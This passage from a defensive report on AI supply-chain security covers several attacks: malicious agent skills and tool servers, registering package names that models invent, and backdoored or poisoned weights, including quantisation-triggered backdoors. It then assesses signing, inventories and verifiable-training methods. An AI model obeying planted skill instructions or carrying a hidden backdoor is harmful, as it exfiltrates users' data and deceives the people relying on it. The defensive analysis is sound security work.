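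Trend Micro reported in June 2025 that attackers were using the flaw to install Flodrix, malware that makes infected computers flood other sites with traffic. The campaign's only connection to AI was the software the attackers exploited, and Trend Micro described no altered model.

Langflow usually sends requests to models that run elsewhere, so an attacker who controls it may find no weights to replace. The attacker can still steal the keys for those models, change an agent's instructions or connect the agent to a different model. The last two would alter the agent's behaviour, but inspecting the original model's weights would not reveal them.

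If a program loads weights from its own disk, an intruder who can write to that disk and restart the program can attack more directly, by replacing the weights. Users then get answers from the intruder's model. Companies can make this harder by storing weights where the server can read but not change them, and by checking the file's cryptographic hash each time the program starts.

### Skills for agents

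People extend agents by installing skills, which are folders of instructions, and sometimes scripts, for particular tasks. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a public store for skills called ClawHub. In early 2026, Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then in the store and found that 341, or 11.9%, were malicious.

Koi linked 335 of the 341 skills to a single campaign. The attackers disguised the skills as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video utilities, and included instructions to first install another program, which was malware. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which steals credentials and also looks for cryptocurrency wallets.

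The 11.9% is a share of the skills listed, not of the skills installed. One group can upload hundreds of near-identical skills that hardly anyone uses, so a user who picked popular skills may have faced a much lower risk. The audit is also better evidence of how easily one campaign could flood the store than of how many separate attackers were using it.

A malicious skill needs no code. An agent reads the skill's instructions as guidance, so a sentence telling it to send a file somewhere may be enough, and a malware scanner would have no malicious code to match. The attack resembles the altered chat templates described earlier, except that the user chooses to add the instructions after installing the model.

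### Tool servers

Agents can also connect to tool servers, programs that let them use outside services such as email or a database. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The server handles whatever the agent sends through it and often holds the password for the service.

In September 2025 Koi Security reported a malicious tool server called postmark-mcp on npm. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, but Postmark had not published it. The first 15 versions worked as described. The next version added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to the package's author. Users who had reviewed an earlier version but allowed automatic updates would have received the malicious one.

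The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi guessed that a fifth of them represented active users and so estimated that 300 organisations were affected. The case is therefore better evidence of what a tool server's author can do than of how many people lost data. The attacker got whatever the agents sent, such as password-reset messages or invoices, without needing to influence the model.

### Packages that a model invented

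Language models that write code sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. An attacker can publish a package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. A coding agent with permission to install packages may install it without anyone reading the name.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., USENIX Security 2025) measured how often models invent package names when writing code. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of their roughly 2.23 million package recommendations, 19.7% named packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models invented more than 205,000 different names.

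An attacker cannot register every possible name, so the risk depends partly on how often models repeat the names they invent. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. Of those names, 43% came back all ten times and 39% never reappeared. An attacker could therefore prompt a popular model many times and register the names it repeats.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Newer agents can also look up a package before installing it, which stops them from installing a name nobody has registered. But a package registered by an attacker would pass that check, so an agent would also have to look at the package's age, author and contents.

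An earlier experiment by Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security showed that people install packages whose names models had invented. Models kept suggesting the name huggingface-cli for a real Hugging Face tool whose package has a different name. Lanyado registered an empty package as huggingface-cli, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems probably made some of those downloads, but the Chinese company Alibaba had also told users of one of its projects to install the package.

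### Why intruders took keys and computing power

Skills, tool servers and invented packages give an attacker access to the machine where an agent works, but the model's weights are often stored elsewhere. If the agent uses a closed model, the attacker cannot reach the weights. If the model runs on the same machine, malware may be able to overwrite that copy of the weights, but the attacker needs a publisher's credentials to change other people's copies.

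Credential theft can therefore be the first step towards replacing weights. A developer's computer or a training cluster may hold a Hugging Face token with permission to publish. Someone who steals such a token can upload altered weights to the real account, where they look like an official update. The intruders on Ray clusters may well have had this opportunity, since Oligo found Hugging Face tokens there.

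Most of these attackers probably had better uses for the access. A cryptocurrency miner earns money as soon as it starts, and a thief can sell a stolen key the same day. A backdoored model is useful to an attacker only after the extra steps described earlier, and criminals who break into hundreds of machines at once have little reason to do that work for each victim.

An intruder who controls a model server may not need a backdoor, even for long-term spying, because that control already lets them read prompts and rewrite answers. Altered weights become valuable when the intruder expects to lose access, because the weights keep working after the company changes its passwords. They can also survive a complete rebuild of the server if the company reloads the same file.

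The record probably understates model tampering somewhat, because a backdoored model attracts less attention than mining or stolen keys. A company that finds a miner may remove it and rebuild the machine without comparing the model's weights with a trusted copy. The comparison takes minutes if the company recorded the file's fingerprint beforehand.

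## What signatures and component records prove

If a company's weights match a fingerprint it recorded earlier, they are genuine only if its copy was genuine when it made the record. A new user has no earlier copy, and an attacker who takes over a hub account can change the fingerprint on the model's page along with the file. Digital signatures help because the developer can use one to vouch for a fingerprint, and someone who controls the hub can't forge it.

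### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a fixed-length number. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight flips about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one. Guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) attempts.

To sign a file, a developer needs a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key. If m is the file and H(m) is its hash, the developer computes

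s = Sign(private key, H(m)).

Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, H(m), s), which succeeds only if someone used the private key to sign that exact hash. The check does not identify the signer, so if a user copies the public key from an impostor's page, the impostor's file will pass.

A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a key belongs to a particular person or organisation. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues certificates that last only a few minutes. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address, and receives a certificate for a new key. The software signs the file and then discards the key, so someone who breaks in later cannot steal it. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require users who check a signature to name the account they expect and the login service that verified it.

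Sigstore also enters each signature in a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot secretly remove them. The log's software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one root hash is left. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the user recalculates the root. For a log with n entries, the proof needs about log₂ n of these hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. If the operator altered an old entry, the root would no longer agree with the ones other people had saved.

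The log accepts signatures on any file, including malware. But a thief who signs in a developer's name leaves a public entry that the developer can notice. The time of the entry also shows that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid, so users can still accept the signature after the certificate expires.

### One signature for many files

A large model usually consists of several weights files along with its settings, tokenizer and chat template. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one list that covers all the files.

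The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) sets out a format for doing this. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer in April 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described the format in June. The software hashes each file and lists the results in a manifest:

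M = {(p₁, H(f₁)), (p₂, H(f₂)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))},

where fᵢ is a file and pᵢ is its place in the folder. The developer signs M and publishes the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Developers can use Sigstore or keys and certificates of their own.

A careful user then does the following:

1. Check that the signature on M is valid, that it belongs to the expected developer and, if the developer used Sigstore, that it is in the log.
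2. Hash the files on disk and compare the results with M.
3. Reject the model if a file has changed, is missing or does not appear in M.
4. Load the model.

The rule about unlisted files matters because attackers often add a file and leave the others unchanged. The fake Privacy Filter release depended on an extra script. If someone had slipped that script into OpenAI's own repository, every file OpenAI had signed would still have matched its signature.

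The signature check needs to happen before the model is loaded, because a malicious pickle file can run its code as soon as it opens. CoSAI recommends checking the signature after the download and again just before loading, in case someone has changed the files in between.

Hashing a large model doesn't take long. The Llama 3.1 model in one of NVIDIA's examples is 131 gigabytes. If one processor core hashes a gigabyte per second, the check takes a little over two minutes, or about 16 seconds with eight cores if the disk can read the data fast enough. CoSAI notes that software can hash separate files at the same time and very large files in portions. Someone who downloads only the safetensors version of a model doesn't have to check the pickle version next to it.

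After the July 2026 break-in, ruling out tampering depended largely on Hugging Face's own records. If the developers had signed their models with keys kept outside Hugging Face, anyone could have checked the files without those records.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. The catalogue's pages show a "Signed" badge, and users can check the signatures with open-source tools. The post includes the page for Meta's Llama 3.1, which users check with NVIDIA's certificate. A valid signature therefore proves that NVIDIA published this copy, but it is not confirmation from Meta that the weights are the ones Meta released. Red Hat, a software company, similarly tells users how to check its own signature on a packaged copy of IBM's Granite 3.1.

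NVIDIA's instructions also have a weak point, because they tell users to download the certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both, and the check would still succeed for a first-time user. Users who had kept the certificate from an earlier visit would be safer.

IBM signs its Granite models too. For versions 5.0 and later, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* lists the certificate fingerprints that users should see when they check a signature. Because users get the fingerprints from IBM's website and the model from somewhere else, an attacker would have to change both. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, users check for a Sigstore signature by a particular IBM email address. In late November 2026, IBM still described model signing as experimental and warned that it might change.

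OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) names Cohere, a Canadian AI company, as another adopter. It also lists plans to work with more model hubs. Hugging Face does not appear to verify these signatures itself, although developers can upload a signature file there like any other file.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's data science site, signed models automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. This requires no effort from the developer, and it would expose an impostor who only copied Meta's name and model card. But someone who steals an account's access token can upload a model as the account holder, and the site would presumably sign that model too. Developers can avoid this problem by signing on their own machines with a key that isn't accessible through the hub account.

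### Build attestations and inventories

A model signature covers the finished files but doesn't record how they were made. That record is called a build attestation, and its usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project. A SLSA attestation gives the hash of the output, the source code and other inputs, the settings, and the system that ran the build.

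The build system signs this statement, so it doesn't rest on the developer's word alone. SLSA levels describe how hard the statement is to fake. At level 1, the statement only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3, the service also keeps the signing key away from the steps the developer wrote. A malicious step in a level 3 build can still damage the output, but it should not be able to forge the statement.

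Fine-tuning or quantising a model can count as a build, with the parent model as an input. Someone who trusts the build system then knows which program and data it used, though proving to a sceptic that a training run happened is a separate problem.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of a program's components and their relationships. Most organisations write SBOMs in SPDX or CycloneDX, and both formats can describe models. In CycloneDX, for example, the draft mapping *Minimum Elements* lists a model as a component of the type "machine-learning-model" and its training datasets as components of the type "data".

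| Record | Who vouches for it | Most useful fields for a model | What the user takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model signature | The developer or publisher | File hashes, signer's identity | That the signer approved the right files and meant no harm |
| SLSA build attestation | The build system | Output hash, source code, parent model, settings | That nobody had taken over the build system |
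| AI inventory | Whoever wrote it, often the developer | Model hash, producer, parent model, datasets | That the entries are true and complete |

The three records are most useful together. An inventory that includes the model's hash applies to one exact set of weights, and when the inventory's author signs it, the signature also covers the hash. Without the hash, a dishonest seller could attach a genuine inventory to a different model.

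### What governments recommend

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its recommended contents for AI inventories in May. Security agencies from the seven countries wrote them with the European Commission. The recommended fields fall into seven groups, covering the inventory itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

For each model, the group asks for a name, version, producer, hash, licence and description of its training. A model can have several producers, so an inventory can list both the company that trained the original model and the one that fine-tuned it. The description should also include the model's lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. For datasets, the fields include a hash, where the data came from, and how it was collected and labelled.

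These fields would have resolved several questions about the earlier attacks, but some fields are loosely defined. The model hash can be a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". Two inventories could therefore give different hashes for the same model, and a hash of the weights alone would not reveal an altered chat template. The template has no field of its own, although attackers used templates in all five malicious models that Düzgün found. Inventory authors can close this gap by using the root hash of an OMS manifest, a single hash that represents the whole list of files.

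For software in general, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations issued updated guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, on 29 July 2026. It calls for authors to sign their inventories and to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. It has no fields for training data, so a developer can follow it fully without naming the documents a model was trained on. It also lets authors omit files that are not code. Model weights could fall under this exception, so a company that buys AI software should ask for the G7 fields as well.

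CISA points out that an author's signature on a component inventory shows only that nobody has changed the inventory since the author signed it. The author may have missed a component or lied about one. Companies can scan the software themselves for missing components, but a scan can't reliably show which documents a model was trained on.

An inventory is most useful after someone has found a problem. When PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 1.107.0, a company with complete inventories could have searched them for that version at once, while a company without them had to examine its machines, including those where LiteLLM was installed as part of another program.

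### What the law requires

Both sets of guidance are voluntary. The clearest binding rule is in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which, according to CISA, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act covers products that businesses supply in the EU, so it probably doesn't cover a volunteer's free upload to a model hub.

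The law firm Morgan Lewis says in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the G7 inventory could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU's separate AI Act. Many of the Act's obligations have yet to take effect. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

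An SBOM requirement is not a signing requirement. A manufacturer could list an unsigned model from a stranger and still have an accurate inventory.

### When a volunteer quantises a signed model

Suppose the developer of our company's model had signed it. The model has 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, or 16 gigabytes in total. A volunteer rounds the weights to 4 bits and publishes a GGUF file of a little over 4 gigabytes. The new file has different bytes, so it has a different hash, and it doesn't appear in the developer's manifest.

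The signature check correctly fails on the volunteer's file, because the developer never approved that file. The check would fail in the same way if the volunteer had added a backdoor, or had only changed the format and preserved every number. The company therefore learns only that it does not have the developer's file, which it already knew.

CoSAI recommends that anyone who alters a model should sign the result. The volunteer's signature then identifies the volunteer, and the company still needs a link back to the original. A signed conversion record could provide the link if it stated the following:

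| Entry | What it lets the company check |
|---|---|
| Root hash of the original model and the identity of its signer | That the volunteer started from the developer's genuine release |
| Conversion program, with its exact version and hash | That the program was a known one, without private changes |
| Quantisation method, settings and hash of any sample data | Whether someone else could repeat the conversion |
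| Hashes of the tokenizer and template before and after | That only the weights changed |
| Hash of the finished GGUF file | That the record belongs to the file the company downloaded |
| Who ran the conversion, on what system and when | Whose word the company is relying on |

If the volunteer writes and signs this record on their own computer, the company has only the volunteer's word that it is accurate. A dishonest volunteer could quantise the model, edit seven neurons and sign a record that leaves out the edit. A hosted build service would make this harder because it would record the steps itself. The company would still have to check the recorded steps, since the service could run an attacker's script and record it like any other step.

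The company can also repeat the conversion by downloading the signed original, running the same program with the same settings and comparing hashes. Quantising a model takes far less computing than training one. If the hashes match, the company no longer needs to trust the volunteer, but it has also made its own copy, so the check makes more sense when a few independent people do it for everyone and sign the result. Some programs may give slightly different numbers on different hardware, and then the testers would have to compare the weights instead of the hashes.

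None of this protects against the attack by Egashira and colleagues, in which quantisation activates the backdoor. The developer's signature would be valid, and anyone who repeated the quantisation would get the same malicious file.

Work on such records has begun, but there is no settled standard. Under OMS, the signature on a converted model is independent of the original's. SPDX and CycloneDX can both name a parent model, but a SLSA attestation for the conversion is not evidence of how the parent was made. Sharif's Internet-Draft, which is a proposal and not a standard, would link signed records from the training data to the model's answers. It also covers verifying quantisation.

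The developer can avoid much of the difficulty by publishing quantised copies itself. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that converts, tests and publishes GGUF versions of Granite models, so users don't need a volunteer to convert them.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned documents will sign the backdoored model, and the signature will be valid. CoSAI suggests that developers also sign claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. These claims are useful because the developer can't later deny making them, but backdoored models do well on ordinary tests. The signature mainly helps investigators, who can be sure which release they are examining and who approved it.

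An attacker who takes over a release system can get a signature without stealing a key. This happened to LiteLLM in October, when the build record listed a look-alike repository. Short-lived keys don't prevent this. A separate approval can help if the attacker can't reach it from the same systems. If an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each of two approvers, and those chances are independent, the chance of compromising both is 0.01%. They weren't independent at LiteLLM, because the attacker had captured both engineers' tokens the same way.

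For ordinary software, someone can also compare the package with its public source code, as GMO Flatt Security did with LiteLLM. Model weights have no source code from which anyone could cheaply rebuild them. The nearest equivalent is to sign the model when training ends and again when it is published, then compare the hashes. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. Comparing the hashes reveals a change made in that period, but not one made during training.

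Malicious publishers can sign models too. Anyone with an email account can get a Sigstore certificate, so the account that uploaded the three timdedid models could have signed them all. A program that showed only "valid signature" would then have made them look safer. A company should therefore keep a list of the developers it trusts and the exact identity each one uses, including any hyphens. After an attack, investigators can search Sigstore's log for other files that the same account signed.

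A signature can also remain valid after people stop trusting the file. Someone who found one of the malicious LiteLLM images today could still verify its signature with the key that LiteLLM used in October. Developers need to publish a list of the hashes of withdrawn releases, and users' software has to check it.

CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model is true only for users who check the signature and who learned the developer's identity from somewhere other than the hub. Nguyen and colleagues found no provenance checks in the common ways programmers load models, so there may be few such users now.

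Automatic checks would cover more models. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a tool that verifies models before they run on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers. The tool was still in early testing when Sigstore described it. Its usefulness depends on how a company sets it to handle unsigned models. If the company lets them run, an attacker can delete a model's signature file instead of forging a signature. If the company blocks them, it also blocks every model whose developer has never signed anything.

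## Checking how a model was made and what it descends from

A valid signature identifies who approved a model, but it doesn't show whether the developer trained the model as it claims, or whether a copy descends from the model whose name it carries. The developer can help to show how it trained the model by keeping records during training. The question of descent usually comes up when someone has a finished model and no records, so they must rely on its weights or its answers.

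### Retraining from saved checkpoints

A verifier could repeat a whole training run and compare the results, but this would take as much computation as the original run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a training record that lets a verifier repeat only small parts of the run. The record was mainly meant for developers who need to prove that they trained a model someone else has stolen.

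The developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every k training steps. It also records the training settings and which examples went into each step, with hashes of the examples so that it can't swap them later. The verifier loads one checkpoint, Wₜ, repeats the next k steps and gets its own weights, W′. It accepts this part of the record if

distance(W′, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ allows for small differences between computers. These differences grow quickly, so the verifier has to work in short stretches. Jia and colleagues retrained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, from the same starting weights and with the data in the same order. After the full training run, the result was about 95% as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. After a single step, the gap was about 0.1%.

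The training run had 78,000 steps in 200 passes through the data. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 39 steps and the verifier repeated only the 39-step stretch with the largest change in each pass, the verifier would retrain 7,800 steps, a tenth of the total. The 2,000 checkpoints would take up about two gigabytes for ResNet-20, but 32 terabytes for a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights.

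The verifier also tests whether the starting weights look random, because a thief could otherwise start from the stolen model and claim that its weights were randomly initialized. A developer who starts from someone else's model must also supply that model's training record.

Researchers soon found ways to forge records that pass these checks. Zhang and colleagues fabricated a series of checkpoints so close together that every gap fell within the verifier's tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues, who include all seven of the original researchers, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that this attack worked only when the tolerance was large. But they also devised forgeries that took less computation and passed under a range of settings. One weakness is that the verifier checks only the largest changes, so a forger can influence which parts of the record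 it checks. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training behaves.

A training log can also list the wrong data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing the examples in a log with different ones that change the weights in almost the same way. A log that passes verification therefore shows only that the listed examples could have produced the model.

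The tolerance δ makes backdoors hard to detect even without forgery. After the last training step, an attacker could make a seven-neuron edit like the one by Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft, which might well move the weights by less than δ.

### Checking the declared data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for signs that a model had trained on the data its developer declared. They relied on the fact that a language model briefly remembers text it has just trained on. If loss measures how badly the model predicts a passage, then

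memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage.

In experiments, a model's memorisation of a passage peaked, on average, at the first checkpoint after it had trained on that passage, then faded. To check for these peaks, the developer gives a verifier its training data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier measures memorisation for about 1% of the passages. If the peaks are missing, the developer may have invented the checkpoints or skipped some of the data.

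The developer must also derive the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset. If the developer later changes even one character of the declared data, the order changes completely and no longer matches the checkpoints. This makes it much harder to invent a different dataset that fits a finished model.

The memorisation test can't reveal text that the developer added secretly, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. But a large addition moves the weights further than usual between two checkpoints, and the verifier can then retrain that stretch to check it. In one test, Choi and colleagues detected program code that added 5%, or about 25 million tokens, to one stretch of training. That is some 60 times the combined length of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor.

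 Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors or small changes to the weights.

It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now often use in the later stages of training, and where the training data don't exist in advance. The verifier also sees everything, which many companies would refuse to allow.

### Making training exactly repeatable

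Two computers that repeat the same training run usually produce slightly different weights, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences and may miss a very small edit. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. Different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies build up over a training run.

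In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the developer calculate at high precision and round after each layer. This removes most discrepancies between GPUs, but sometimes two GPUs get results just on either side of a rounding boundary. The developer therefore records which way it rounded numbers near a boundary, and an auditor copies those decisions when repeating the training. The weights then matched exactly across three types of GPU. For GPT-2, a small language model, the auditor had to correct only about 20 numbers per step.

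Both sides hash their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they search for the first checkpoint whose hashes don't match. Each comparison halves the range, so searching 1,000 checkpoints takes about ten comparisons. A judge then repeats only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. A dishonest developer could still choose among slightly different models by manipulating its rounding decisions, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that it couldn't plant a chosen backdoor this way.

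Another solution is to make every computer add in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library, RepOps, that does this. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn later used RepOps to train a language model from scratch. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit.

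Exact replay is slow. Gensyn's training ran at about a fifth of the speed of standard software. Its model trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo. Gensyn describes its RepOps library as proprietary, so an auditor who uses only RepOps also relies on Gensyn for the check.

One person can't replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. How much a partial check would reveal depends on how an attacker spreads the poison. Suppose someone secretly added 250 poisoned documents, each in a different step, and volunteers replayed a random 1% of the 80,957 steps. They would hit at least one poisoned step with a probability of about

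1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If all 250 documents were in one step, the probability would be only 1%. They would fit, taking up about 9% of a typical step's 4.7 million tokens, but a model might not retain a backdoor from a single step.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) shift most of the checking to the developer. A program on the developer's machine fingerprints the weights after every update, records hashes of the data and replays randomly chosen training steps. Outsiders can then check the signed record with little computation and without seeing the training method. But the developer controls the machine and may be dishonest, so the practical version relies on what Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption, that the developer can't alter the program or copy its secret keys. The guarantee is also weaker when there are fewer false updates, so an attacker who needs only a few is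 more likely to escape detection.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The developer publishes hash-like commitments to its data and weights. It then expresses the training calculations as equations and produces a short proof that the hidden numbers satisfy them. The verifier can check the proof without retraining the model or trusting the developer's hardware.

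Producing the proof is the slow part. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is long, often random and far more complex. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites an early system that took 16.7 seconds to prove a calculation that normally took 1.5 seconds on a small image network. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights. But the method is improving quickly. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that took less than a second per update for a model of that size.

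Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the developer uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers all the calculations in a LoRA training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports an average of 16.8 seconds to prove a step with 2,048 tokens and a small adapter. Proving 10,000 such steps would take about 47 hours, which a company might accept for an important model. At the same rate, one machine would need roughly 104 years for the 400 billion tokens in Gensyn's run, and would still prove only the training of an adapter.

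*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) estimates computing times for 14 language models from four families, including Llama and Qwen2.5. The estimates are sums of times measured for individual operations, not for complete training runs.

### Secure hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the computer's operating system can't read or change. When a program starts there, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing a remote attestation. The verifier compares the hash with the hash of the expected training program. If the program also records hashes of its data and of the finished weights, the attestation can link the weights to the data.

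*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. Srivastava and colleagues add that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU can destroy the guarantee. A dishonest developer has physical access to its own GPUs and plenty of time to try to extract a key.

For years these environments existed mainly on central processors, which are too slow to train large models. *PAL\*M* (2026) notes that newer GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 have them too. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise for older equipment, in which an ordinary GPU does the heavy arithmetic and a protected program on the central processor repeats random parts of it. Large models also need many machines working together, and *Atlas* (2025) leaves coordination between several secure environments to future work.

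| Method | What the developer supplies | What the verifier learns | Cost | Scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from checkpoints (Jia and colleagues) | Checkpoints, settings, data and its order | That the repeated parts roughly match | Retraining the chosen parts, plus storage | ResNet-50, about 23 million weights |
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | Data, code and checkpoints | That the model trained on most of the declared data | From 1.3% of the training cost | 1 billion weights |
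| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Data, settings, hashes and rounding decisions | Whether the weights match exactly | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus a full audit run | 117 million weights, fine-tuning only |
| Reproducible operations (Donaghy and colleagues) | Data, code, checkpoints and hashes | Whether each replayed step matches exactly | About 5 times the training time | 1.61 billion weights |
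| Monitored training (Liu and Sharma) | A signed record from a protected program | That false updates are unlikely, and whether given data went in | Up to 1.19 times the training time | 2.02 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitments and a proof | That the proven calculations are correct | Seconds to minutes per step in the examples above | 10 million weights for full training, with estimates for larger models |
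| Secure hardware | A signed attestation | Which program ran on a genuine chip | Slower training | One secure environment in *Atlas* |

### When an honest record describes poisoned training

All these methods check, with varying strictness, that W = Train(D), where D is the declared data and W is the finished weights. If D contains enough poisoned documents, an honest developer who follows the declared procedure will produce a backdoored model, and the proof that they followed it will still be correct.

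Gensyn's dataset contains about 332 million documents, mostly from the web. If someone had planted 250 poisoned documents there, they would make up less than one in a million. Every replayed step would still match, because the volunteers would be training on the same documents. An auditor can be certain which documents went in, but still has to work out what the model learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an audit lets people be absolutely certain which biases a model may contain.

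The record does rule out two other explanations, that the developer secretly used extra data or that someone edited the weights afterwards. Investigators who suspect a particular trigger can also search the data for it. Outsiders can't do this for DeepSeek-R1, which Pliny the Liberator is said to have poisoned. For private data, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the dataset and later proves that its answers to auditors' questions about the data are correct. An auditor could check whether a phrase appears in the dataset without seeing the rest.

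### Testing for shared ancestry

Few models come with such records, so a company that wants to know where a copy came from usually has to compare it with possible parents. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical test that uses the models' weights. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that two models started from independent random weights.

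The test compares the models' actual similarity with what chance would produce. For this it needs altered copies that independent training would have been just as likely to produce. One way to make them is to shuffle the neurons within a layer, because their order has no effect on what the network does. If the models are unrelated, neuron 12 in one has no reason to resemble neuron 12 in the other, so shuffling should make no difference. If one descends from the other, the original order should match much better. With N shuffled copies,

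p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) / (N + 1).

If none of 99 copies is as similar, p is 0.01, meaning that unrelated models would match this strongly at most 1% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the models are unrelated.

The test correctly identified every related pair among all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, and it remained effective after long fine-tuning. Testing 210 unrelated pairs at a threshold of p ≤ 0.01 would produce about two false matches on average. Keeping the chance of any false match below 1% would require a threshold of about 1 in 21,000, and therefore at least that many shuffled copies.

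A thief could defeat the basic test by shuffling a stolen model's neurons, so the researchers also developed a version that first matches up the two models' neurons. An attacker who has added a backdoor normally wants the model's ancestry to be visible, because the altered copy is more convincing if it looks like a descendant of a trusted model. Hiding the ancestry would help an attacker mainly if the parent were already known to be dangerous.

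Other tests need only the models' answers, so a company can use them on a model it can't download. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives the same prompts to the suspect model, its possible parents and some control models. If a control's answers are the most similar to the suspect's, the test reports no parent. Otherwise, it checks whether chance could explain why the most similar candidate resembles the suspect more than the controls do.

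Suppose the suspect agrees with a candidate parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 500. The null hypothesis is that the true rates are equal. A standard comparison of two proportions gives

z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 4.5,

which would happen by chance about four times in a million. The risk grows with the number of comparisons. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, have a 40% chance of at least one false match. The researchers therefore set a limit on the chance of any false match across the whole set of tests, called the family-wise error rate.

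This limit doesn't cover badly chosen controls. Two models that share no weights may still agree unusually often because they trained on similar data or because one learned from the other's answers. *Stemma* (2026) also tests ancestry from text answers, and treats such models as unrelated unless one derives from the other. It needs more detailed access to the original model and assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to avoid detection.

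After someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, an ancestry test can identify descendants whose publishers never named the base model. The test can't show that a copy is safe, because a backdoored copy also descends from the original.

### Comparing a copy with its original

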